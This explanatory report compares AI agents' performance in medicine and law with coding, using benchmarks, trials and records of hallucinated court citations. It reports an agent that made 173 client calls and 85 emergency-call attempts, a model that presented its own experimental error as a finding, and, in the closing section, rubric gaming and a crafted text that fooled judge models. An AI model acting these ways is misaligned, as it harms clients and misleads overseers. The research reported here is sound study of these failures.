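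The models in that study, including GPT-4o, date from 2024. Newer models ask more questions, which may help with the first problem, but a person still has to recognise good advice and act on it.

In a randomised study by Wu, Haredasht and colleagues in 2026, 101 American generalist physicians wrote management plans for six NOHARM cases each: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored higher when physicians had access to AI. But the assisted physicians scored below many AI systems working alone, and they often left out useful recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them.

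Physicians who used the assistant sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more was not associated with better plans. Adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans or the advice alone, so the physicians evidently knew things that GPT-5.4's advice left out. However, this was calculated afterwards, and accepting every recommendation would also mean accepting the bad ones.

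### Results in real clinics

Few studies have examined AI advice in the care of actual patients. The largest early study took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya with more than 100 clinical officers, who treat patients but are not physicians. Penda's first AI assistant, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda then redesigned the tool to give feedback automatically at key moments of a visit, while limiting alerts so that clinicians wouldn't start to ignore them. The redesign addresses one weakness in the American study, where physicians had to decide for themselves when to consult the model.

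The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the new tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. The tool may still have improved patients' health, but a benefit would be hard to detect because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway.

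The tool ran on GPT-4o, and current models are much stronger. New models come out faster than trials finish, so by the time a trial reports its results, clinics can usually buy a better system than the one it tested. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a newer type of system, which talks with patients, in a primary care clinic. Feasibility studies test whether a larger trial is practical, and are usually too small to show whether patients recover sooner.

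Strong evidence already shows that AI systems can answer medical questions and diagnose written cases at least as well as physicians, and reasonable evidence shows that clinicians make fewer errors with their help. But this evidence is of little use for judging an agent that acts alone. At Penda, clinicians could reject bad suggestions, so the error rates measure the clinician and the tool together. PhysicianBench lets agents place orders by themselves, but in isolated copies of a record system, where no pharmacist questions a strange dose and no patient calls about a missing referral. Its results can't show how many of an agent's mistakes a working clinic would catch, or how many patients the rest would harm.

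## How well do AI systems perform in law?

Vals AI, a company that evaluates models on professional work, tests AI agents with its *Legal Research Bench*. In one public sample question, a freight company in Virginia leases two refrigerated trailers, and both break down within four months. The manufacturer promised to repair them but has gone bankrupt. The freight company stops paying rent and asks its lawyer whether it may do so, and whether the leasing company is responsible for the trailers.

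The answer to both questions is no. The freight company chose the trailers itself and the leasing company only financed them, so the arrangement is a "finance lease". Under Virginia law, a business with a finance lease must keep paying even if the goods fail.

### What counts as a correct result?

Legal research means finding the rule that applies to a problem and learning how courts have interpreted it. The trailer question has a correct answer because a statute settles it. Other research questions have no correct answer, for instance because two appeals courts disagree, and the best result is then an accurate account of the disagreement.

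Reviewing a contract involves finding what it says and working out what follows from it. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, separates questions about a single term from ones that require connecting several parts of a contract. Anyone who reads the trailer lease can confirm that it contains no warranty from the leasing company. Whether the freight company should have signed such a lease is a matter of judgment that depends on the price and the alternatives.

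Drafting rarely has a single correct result. If the freight company wants a lower rent, a friendly letter and one that threatens to return the trailers could both be good. A draft can still be plainly wrong, for example if it misstates the rent or concedes a point for no reason.

In a matter with many documents, it is hardest to check that nothing is missing. Suppose a buyer wants to know which of the freight company's contracts the other party could cancel after a sale. A lawyer can confirm each clause in an agent's report by opening the contract, but confirming ten clauses won't reveal an eleventh that the agent overlooked. Benchmark designers avoid this difficulty by planting the problems themselves, so they have a complete list.

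### Three kinds of citation error

Lawyers back up their claims with authorities, mainly statutes and earlier court decisions. An AI system can invent an authority, cite a real one that doesn't support the claim, or omit one that matters.

A simple lookup will show whether a Virginia decision that a memo on the trailers relies on exists. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers developers a free tool that checks citations against more than 18 million in its database, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

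Checking that a citation exists won't catch the error if the memo cites section 8.2A-212 of Virginia's code to argue that the leasing company guaranteed the trailers. The section is real and creates a guarantee for many leases, but only someone who reads it will notice that it excludes finance leases. In Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware dispute, the defendants complained that a brief contained fabricated quotations. The opposing lawyers admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a correction. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place.

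A real decision may also no longer be valid law because a later court overturned it. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a database that tracks how later decisions treat earlier ones.

Omissions are the hardest errors to find. A memo could leave out section 8.2A-407, which makes the rent on a finance lease unconditional, and advise the company to stop paying. Every authority in the memo might be real and accurately described, so a reviewer who checked each citation would find nothing wrong. To find the omission, she would have to research the question herself.

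### Legal research

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024), the best-known early measurement, is a preregistered study of AI tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, two of the largest legal publishers. These tools search a legal database and write their answers from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" citations. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 working without a legal database. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its source did not support it, so these figures include many answers that cited real cases.

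By October 2025, a Vals AI report had found that AI products matched or beat lawyers on accuracy, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The test used 200 questions on US law and covered ChatGPT and three specialist products, but the market leaders were absent, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

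Vals AI's newer test, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), sets a higher standard. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed its 413 questions, spending about four hours on each. Each question is graded on nine criteria on average, and an answer is fully correct only if it meets them all and every link in it leads to the authority it names. Agents can search the web and a case-law database for up to three hours.

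GPT-5.4 grades the answers. On a sample of 341 criteria, it agreed with the majority of three attorneys 87.4% of the time, about as often as the attorneys agreed with each other (83.4%).

Claude Opus 4.8 did best of 13 models released between February and June 2026, earning 85.4% of the available points but getting only 42.9% of the questions fully correct. In about 41% of failures across all 13 models, the agent missed at least one of the most heavily weighted criteria, which include the central legal conclusion. In only about one failure in 17 (4.3% of runs), the agent met every criterion and failed because of a bad link.

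Agents got 20.4% of questions fully correct when they had to reconcile several legal authorities, compared with 29.9% of other questions. Searching more did not ensure a better score. Kimi K2.6 made about 112 tool calls per question, compared with 29 calls for Claude Opus 4.8, but got only 15.5% right. Search was still essential, as Claude Opus 4.8's score fell to 8.7% without any tools.

The best scores have risen since. On 5 November 2026, Vals AI listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 55.8% on the 208 questions it keeps for testing. Three other models were one question behind, so the ranking at the top means little. Newer or generally stronger models did not always score higher. GPT-6 Astra got 39.4%, while the older GPT-5.5 got 40.4%. The best score also differed by subject, at 80% on health law and 45.5% on family law, though family law had only 22 questions.

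These scores don't contradict the 2025 finding that AI products match lawyers, because Drozdov and colleagues compare the agents with an answer key, not with attorneys doing the same research. Lawyers might also miss one of nine required points. Each model answered each question only once, so the scores don't measure consistency.

The attorneys included only questions whose answers were objective enough for them to agree on. Drozdov and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out strategy, negotiation, advising clients and many drafting choices.

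### Work for a law firm

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark covers more of this work, with about 1,250 public tasks from 24 practice areas. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) explains that the company started from real matters handled by practising lawyers and divided them into tasks a junior lawyer might get. The instructions average 50 words, and the agent has to work out which of the client's files are relevant.

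In one task, a fictional company is for sale for $458 million. The agent must find every contract that gives the other party new rights if the company is sold, rate the risks and write a memo for the board. The files include eight important contracts and other papers that may be irrelevant. Harvey planted nine legal issues and wrote 57 criteria about them. One criterion is that the memo points out that an exclusive licence stops being exclusive after a sale. Another is that it calculates the client's total financial exposure.

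A task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that identifies eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because either missing risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes.

Two companies run Harvey's 120 private tasks independently. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* uses GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as graders. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses three newer models and gives no credit for a task if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning a statement at odds with the client's documents that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The scores of the two are not comparable with each other, but both show the same gap between partial and full credit:

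| Test (2026) | Best agent | Partial credit | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Research Bench, October paper | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% of points | 42.9% of questions |
| Harvey's tasks, run by Vals AI, 19 November | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% of criteria | 27.1% of tasks |
| Harvey's tasks, run by Artificial Analysis, early December | Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% of criteria | 20.8% of tasks |

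Long rubrics explain much of the gap between criteria met and tasks completed. *Parthenon Law* (2026) reports a median of 57 criteria per public task. If the private tasks are similar, an agent that meets 96.3% of the criteria misses about two per task. If the misses were spread randomly, it would complete only 12% of tasks. Gemini 4 Argon completed more than twice as many, so its misses must be concentrated in some of the tasks. With randomly spread misses, an agent would have to meet 98.8% of the criteria to complete half the tasks.

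Requiring full credit also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly rejected 1% of criteria at random, a perfect memo with 57 criteria would pass only 56% of the time. Faulty criteria are worse, because a single impossible criterion makes the whole task impossible to pass. Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the private tasks before Vals AI's current version. Those criteria could have made up to 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to pass.

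Harvey's comparison with a report that misses two risks in ten is too harsh for some failures. Harvey's criteria include formatting choices and dollar amounts as well as legal conclusions. The task scores don't distinguish between a badly formatted table, which a partner who spots it can fix in a minute, and a missed contract, which is more serious.

Checking for hallucinations changes the ranking considerably. These figures come from Artificial Analysis:

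| Model (2026) | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Tasks fully correct without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria of these four models but made more than one misleading statement per task. A memo earns points for containing what the rubric lists, and the rubric may have no criterion for a false statement that nobody anticipated. OpenAI's two strongest entries made a misleading statement in at most about one task in 17. For these models, missing or inadequate content is now a much bigger problem than invented content, at least when they work from documents they are given.

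*Parthenon Law* found that, with the same model, a scaffold designed for legal work raised the share of criteria met by 7 to 14 percentage points, to about 90% for the stronger models. But none of the configurations it compared fully completed more than 12% of the public tasks. The models it tested were from the first half of 2026, and the best scores on the private tasks are now about twice as high.

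Some lawyers doubt that legal drafting should be graded against a list of criteria. Thomson Reuters (2026) argues that yes-or-no criteria can hide failures that an experienced attorney would notice. In one task from its own benchmark, an agent has to write a client a memo on possible defences to an antitrust complaint. Such a memo could mention every defence and still leave the client unsure what to do. Thomson Reuters sells a competing legal assistant, so it has an interest in how buyers judge these products. *JudgmentBench* (2026) allows a direct comparison of grading methods, because experts graded the same legal work both with rubrics and by choosing which of two versions they preferred.

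A simple checklist could miss important flaws in a legal brief. Hicks describes research by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Such a brief would help the client's opponent, even though every citation in it could be correct.

### Clients who leave things out

Harvey's agents get a complete file and don't have to speak to anyone. Litil Labs' *Malpractice Bench* (2026), published in December, has 11 models represent simulated clients. Each case begins with an email, such as one from a father whose former partner is about to move their child to another state. The agent then has up to 200 turns to write emails, make phone calls and file court papers, while other AI agents play the client and the opposing lawyer. Clients forget attachments and get deadlines wrong.

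The test has separate scores for how often an agent served its client and how often it committed malpractice. Across 641 cases, Litil Labs saw agents do work that ranged from skilled lawyering to things no lawyer would do. One agent running on a DeepSeek model, hired to review four pages, called its client 173 times and tried to call the emergency services 85 times. A real client would have stepped in before the 173rd call, but even a few unnecessary calls to the police or the other side could do harm before anyone intervened.

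### A controlled trial with law students

Most law firms use AI to assist lawyers, so it also matters how people work with it. In a randomised trial by Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, published in 2025 as *AI-Powered Lawyering*, upper-level law students completed six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, Vincent AI or no AI. Vincent AI is a legal tool that searches for sources before it answers. o1-preview was an early example of a model that reasons at length before answering.

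Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the quality of the students' work, which GPT-4 had not done consistently in earlier research. They also raised productivity, meaning quality relative to the time spent, in five of the six tasks. The significant productivity gains ranged from about 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and from 34% to 140% with o1-preview. The largest gains were in demanding work such as writing a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint.

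Students who used o1-preview wrote deeper analysis, but their work included some hallucinations, or invented content. Students who used Vincent AI had about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI. A tool can therefore make people faster and better on average while adding a kind of error that is especially damaging in court.

Students may catch fewer mistakes than experienced lawyers, and no client's case depended on the result. Both tools are also about two years old. The trial is still good evidence that AI can help with legal work well before it can do it alone, as the study at Penda Health's clinics found for diagnosis.

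### What lawyers hand over

AI use is already widespread in law firms. Hicks cites a summer 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working temporarily at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Another survey found that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work.

Handing whole tasks to agents seems harder. In October 2026, The Information's *‘Skeptical’ Lawyers Highlight Growing Pains of AI Agents* reported that many executives expect office workers outside software engineering to need time before they can use the newest tools well. Harvey expects lawyers to increasingly delegate work and review the result, with people more closely involved in tasks where agents struggle.

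Neither the surveys nor Harvey's forecast shows which tasks firms now delegate to AI. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a long email counts as a user, and so does one who lets an agent draft a merger agreement. Public evidence is better for cases where delegation went wrong, because courts write about them.

### False citations in court

In the most famous of these cases, Mata v. Avianca, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline because their legal database gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned whether the decisions were real, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. On 22 June 2023, the judge ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He also made them write to their client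 and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake decision.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has recorded such cases in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, since April 2025. It lists seven misrepresented decisions in the Mata filings as well as the invented ones, so one filing can contain both kinds of error.

The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases in the database in May 2025. The total rose to 1,455 a year later and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most cases involve people who represent themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers. Specialist tools have not ended the problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes filings that a federal court reviewed in October 2026. Their author admitted taking legal propositions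 from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

The growth in Charlotin's count does not show that AI systems make mistakes more often. Suppose people file 1,000 documents written with AI in one year, and 5% contain an invented case. That makes 50 bad filings. If they file 10,000 the next year and 1% contain an invented case, there are 100 bad filings, even though the error rate has fallen by four fifths. Nobody knows how many filings people write with AI, so nobody can calculate the error rate from Charlotin's count.

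The count also leaves out fake citations that the opposing lawyer misses or the judge ignores, because Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. Other trackers have different rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had reached 100 cases by October 2026, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

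The number of new cases may be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Some of the latest drop may disappear as he finds more cases. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he told Robert that he doesn't consider the total very large. But lawyers may also have started checking that the cases they cite exist, which would remove invented cases but leave misdescribed ones.

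*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) measured how often several models invent citations. It had them write documents like those that had caused trouble in court, then checked more than 8,000 citations against Westlaw. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher rate than a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. At GPT-5.1's rate, a brief with 20 citations would contain 1.3 invented ones on average. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including lesser-known ones that are harder to verify, so checking a brief took more work even where the error rate was no higher.

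People make citation errors too. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) summarises a study of millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025. The study found no spike in invalid citations after chatbots appeared. About 6% of citations were defective each year, including the years before ChatGPT.

That figure measures something different from GPT-5.1's, although the two are almost identical. A citation with a mistyped page number is defective, but a judge can usually still find the case, which is impossible if the case was invented. Ordinary mistakes are also so common that thousands of invented cases would barely change the rate. If a year's filings contained 10 million citations and 600,000 were defective, another 5,000 invented ones would raise the rate only from 6% to about 6.05%. The filings also end in 2025, while more than half of the cases in Charlotin's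 database date from 2026.

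## Why is coding ahead of medicine and law?

In late 2026 the best agents solved 99.4% of the tasks in one coding benchmark but fully completed 27.1% of the tasks in one legal benchmark. The benchmarks differ in task length and in how strictly they are graded, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure how far ahead coding is. A fair comparison has to use the same method across several occupations.

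### How large is the gap?

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, makes such a comparison. Professionals from 55 fields contributed projects they had already completed for work, many of which took days or weeks. A program scores most of the agents' results by comparing them with the expert's version.

In June, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment. They averaged about 50% to 55% in business and legal work, a single domain in the benchmark, and less than 25% in education. Law was therefore not far behind the mathematical work that most resembles programming. These scores include partial credit. The best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, earned full credit on only 24.0% of all tasks.

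The ranking of domains is rough because the published results cover only 152 tasks in 13 domains, or about 12 per domain. If scores on single tasks typically differ from the domain average by 35 points, the average of 12 tasks has a standard error of about 10 points, so the smaller gaps between domains could be chance. The two models had similar strengths and weaknesses, but they attempted the same tasks, so a few unusually hard ones in a domain would have lowered both models' scores there.

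Law looks worse on a newer benchmark. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 domains, including law, finance and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra led overall in late November with 19.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Kan and colleagues call the legal and finance tasks extremely difficult, but they also call GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering. Some of the difficulty in law comes from the scoring, because the legal tasks normally earn either full credit or none.

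Two other benchmarks cover several occupations. *ShellBench* (2026) describes GDPval, in which experts in 44 occupations choose between a model's work and a professional's without knowing which is which. Ordinary scores can be low in one occupation simply because its tasks are harder, and this comparison avoids that problem. *APEX-Agents* (2026) has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, each estimated to take an experienced professional one to two hours. Its results can show whether agents do better at law than at banking, but not how either compares with coding.

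Medicine is harder to compare with coding because GDPx includes biology but no patient care, and even its biology scores partly reflect how often models refuse tasks. Gemini 4 Neon has the best biology score, which Kan and colleagues attribute mainly to more frequent refusals by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Medicine is not behind in answering health questions or diagnosing written cases, where models now outscore physicians in separate tests. AI products had also matched lawyers' accuracy on research questions by 2025. Coding is most clearly ahead in how often people give agents whole tasks and let them act.

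### Four explanations

There are four common explanations for this lead. More than one can be true, but they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Developers can train models on work that a program checks. | Agents do worse on hard-to-check tasks in every occupation, including software, even when they have all the facts. |
| Coding agents have access to more of the facts they need. | Agents in medicine and law catch up when someone gives them all the facts, and coding agents do worse when they have to ask for them. |
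| Institutions and liability slow the use of AI in medicine and law. | Agents pass realistic tests of whole tasks but few organisations let them act. Work without licences or malpractice claims is automated sooner. |
| Benchmarks favour coding. | Coding loses much of its lead under a common standard, and coding scores fall on ordinary software work. |

### Training on work that a program can check

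Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its attempts at a task more than others. In one common version, the model makes several attempts, perhaps eight, to repair the same fault in a program. Software runs the tests on each attempt and gives it a reward $r_i$ of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. It then compares each reward with the average for the group:

$$A_i = r_i-\bar r.$$

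Next, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. The steps in an attempt become more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so $A_i$ is +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. If all eight pass or all eight fail, $A_i$ is zero for every attempt and the model learns nothing from that task. Developers repeat this process over many tasks.

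The method depends on being able to check results quickly and easily and to restart from the same point. Doctors often can't do either. The patient with adrenal insufficiency can't try eight different doses from the same starting point, and it may take weeks to see whether one dose has helped. Many patients also recover whatever the doctor does. Suppose 80% of patients recover within a month under an ordinary plan and 85% under a better one. A trial would need about 900 patients on each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas one run of a good test suite can show whether a software repair works.

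Legal outcomes can take even longer. A court may rule years after a lawyer writes a brief, or the parties may settle first. A good brief can also lose. When two appeals courts disagree about the law, there may be no agreed answer to train on.

Doctors and lawyers could instead grade the written work, but at ten minutes per attempt, a physician would need more than 13,000 hours to grade eight attempts at each of 10,000 tasks. Experts also disagree. If a grader gives the wrong verdict at random on a share $\varepsilon$ of attempts, the average difference in reward between good and bad work shrinks from 1 to $1-2\varepsilon$. Measuring that difference with the same precision then takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many attempts, or 2.8 times if 20% of the verdicts are wrong. Training with random disagreement therefore requires more graded attempts but is still possible.

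AI progress has fit this explanation fairly well. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Models that reason before answering, which developers train more heavily with reinforcement learning, improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

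The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it also tests programming and scores the results automatically. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on this kind of setup. If so, automatic scoring makes training possible, but models improve mainly where developers use it to train them. The evidence is weak because WeirdML's results cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

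### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November 2026 measurements, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks with no automatic check. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring the arguments.

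The philosophy task helps us choose between the explanations. A model that scores an argument is given the whole argument, so missing facts can't explain a poor result. Liability can't explain it either, because nobody is harmed or sued over a bad score. The remaining difference from coding is that no program can check whether a score is right, which is the difference the training explanation predicts.

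The test-design result is weaker evidence. Being "useful" to METR's researchers is a high standard that many capable outsiders might not meet. Models are also improving. METR calls Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

In a similar comparison within one workplace, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on regular tasks from five areas of Epoch AI's work, including graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in October, each meeting an average of 65% of the criteria. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

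Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the length limit for their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models, although it had all the information it needed to notice the mistake. The code had run, but there was no test for whether the conclusion made sense.

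This comparison is small and comes from a single institute, and the same people chose the tasks and set the standard. They also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, which lowered the average score. But since all the tasks come from one employer, differences between professions or their legal rules can't explain why coding went better than design. Newer models did not meet the standard either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two in the title, met it in November.

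The failures in *Agents' Last Exam* suggest that agents also lack practice with the tools of other professions. About three quarters of the failures by Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code scaffold came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. Agents often wrote a quick script instead of opening the specialised software an expert would use, although graphical software was the main tool for 34% of the public tasks. Sun and colleagues suspect that models are trained on far more coding-like work than work from other professions. They did not test this by training a model on more professional tasks.

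### Facts that are not in the file

A code repository holds most of what a programmer needs, including the program, its tests and a history of changes. If something is unclear, a coding agent can run the program and see what happens. A doctor may need to ask a tired patient whether she has been skipping her tablets, because the record shows only that the clinic prescribed them. A lawyer may need to ask whether a client would rather win the dispute or keep the other company as a customer.

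AI has struggled in both medicine and coding when it had to get the facts from people. In the Oxford study, models given full written scenarios did far better than people using the models for help, partly because those people left out important information. Coding agents also struggled in the simulated software company, where they had to collect the requirements from their colleagues. Coding therefore loses much of its advantage when the facts are not in the repository.

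Even when agents are given the facts, their scores in medicine and law remain below the best coding scores. The agents in Harvey's legal tasks receive the client's files, and those in PhysicianBench can search the patient's record, but both still leave most tasks incomplete. *APEX-Agents* also gives agents the files they need. To create those files, teams of professionals carried out projects in roles such as partner and associate. Such benchmarks test whether an agent can work from a full file, but they leave out the conversations that would normally have supplied the information in it.

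Current benchmarks rarely test those conversations. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds that benchmarks concentrate on skills such as getting information and working with computers, and recommends giving more attention to interaction with others. Published scores may therefore understate how much missing facts hold agents back in medicine and law.

### Permission and liability

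An organisation may have good reasons not to use even an agent that performs well. A software team can usually reverse a faulty change, but a wrong dose may permanently harm a patient, and a missed deadline may cause a client to lose a claim. The professional who approved the work may also be held responsible. Courts have already fined lawyers for submitting court decisions that a chatbot invented, so other lawyers have reason to be careful even if newer models invent fewer.

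Liability is a good explanation for why models that diagnose written cases well rarely treat patients alone, but it does little to explain low scores on benchmarks, where no patient or client can sue. For example, an agent that leaves out a referral in a simulated record system has made a mistake whatever the liability rules are.

Freelance work is a useful comparison because most of it requires no licence. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests agents on real projects from platforms such as Upwork, across 23 sectors including architecture, video editing, data analysis and game development. Evaluators compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a client would pay for it. According to Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026), the best agent in mid-2026 succeeded on 4.17%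 of the projects. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and stronger models have appeared since.

Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who worked on the index, attributes the agents' poor results to unreliability, since they complete parts of the projects but rarely the whole. She recommends using agents to speed up work that a person still reviews, such as a 30-minute task that might take 10 minutes with an agent's help. Agents should have done much better on these projects if liability were the main obstacle. But the index covers neither medicine nor law, so it can't show how much liability adds to the problem in those fields.

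Nearly all summer associates in one 2026 survey used AI at work, so fear of liability has not kept AI out of law firms. That fear seems more likely to affect which tasks lawyers give to AI and how much of its work they review. Limited use could also slow improvement, because developers learn less about the mistakes agents would make on tasks nobody gives them.

### Tests that favour coding

Coding's high scores partly reflect which tasks people choose to test. Someone who wants a cheap benchmark will choose repairing a known fault over designing a program that employees will like, because existing tests can score the repair. Naam argues that this selection biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks even within computer science.

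The selection of tasks can have a large effect on scores. GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold completes 82% of Terminal-Bench, a set of about 100 command-line tasks. It completes only 23.3% of the 105 tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* that run on Linux and don't require a graphical screen. These tasks are longer and come from many professions, so the 59-point difference isn't due to selection alone. But it shows that a high score on one set of computer tasks is weak evidence of a high score on another.

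*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* describes legal and management work as highly digitised but underrepresented in agent benchmarks. A shortage of benchmarks can slow the technology's progress, because developers use them to decide what to improve. Sun and colleagues argue that progress tends to speed up once a field has a widely used test with verifiable answers, as happened with image recognition.

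The researchers' own benchmark may make law look closer to coding than it is, because they accepted only tasks with checkable results. In their example, they reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters in favour of one to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. The same rule would favour a legal filing with known contents over a letter that has to persuade an opponent. The scores for business and legal work therefore mostly reflect the tasks that are easiest to check.

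AI does fairly well on legal tasks when the results can be checked, and much worse on coding tasks when they are messy, so whether work can be checked seems to matter more than which profession it belongs to. Both the training explanation and the benchmark explanation predict this pattern. But benchmark selection can't explain why the same models did better on coding than on design when Epoch used its ordinary standards for both. Of the four explanations, training has the strongest support, although missing facts and liability probably account for much of the caution in clinics and law firms.

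### The case that the gap will close

In 2025 METR compared time horizons across several kinds of work. Horizons for software, competition mathematics and science questions were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. If medicine and law follow the same pattern, agents in those fields will eventually handle tasks as long as those coding agents handle today.

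However, a weaker field can catch up with coding only if its horizon grows faster. A horizon 40 times shorter than coding's is 5.3 doublings behind, and one 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind. If both horizons double every four months, the weaker field reaches today's coding level in 21 to 27 months, but by then coding has advanced by just as many doublings. METR's comparison included neither medicine nor law, and one field it did include, self-driving, improved much more slowly than the rest.

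Training on expert rubrics could provide that faster growth. Experts write the grading criteria once, and a second model, called a judge, can then check thousands of answers against them. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets, instead of the 1 or 0 that a test suite gives.

Researchers at Scale AI reported in 2025 that this method improved a model's answers to medical questions more than training on a single overall grade from a judge. Medicine and law now have tens of thousands of written criteria that could be used for this training. Models' judgment is also improving. Epoch has partly automated the chart-making task it removed from its test, and METR's staff see progress in the tests that models design.

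### How rubrics and judges can be exploited

A model trained on a rubric learns to satisfy the rubric, which may differ from doing good work. If the rubric rewards necessary tests but doesn't penalize unnecessary ones, a model can raise its score by recommending every test it can think of. A patient who followed that advice would spend more, undergo needless procedures and perhaps get false alarms.

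In law, work that scores higher on a rubric can still be less sound. On Harvey's tasks, Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria than GPT-6.2 Astra but made far more misleading statements. Nobody has shown that training on rubrics caused this, but a reward based only on those criteria would have favoured Muse Spark's work.

Judge models can be fooled even more directly. In 2024 Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues wrote one text that was designed to confuse a judge model and answered no question. They submitted it in reply to every question on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular test that compares a model's answers with those of a version of GPT-4. The judge preferred this text about 86% of the time, after an adjustment for length. Current judges are stronger and may resist that trick, but training can search for new tricks automatically.

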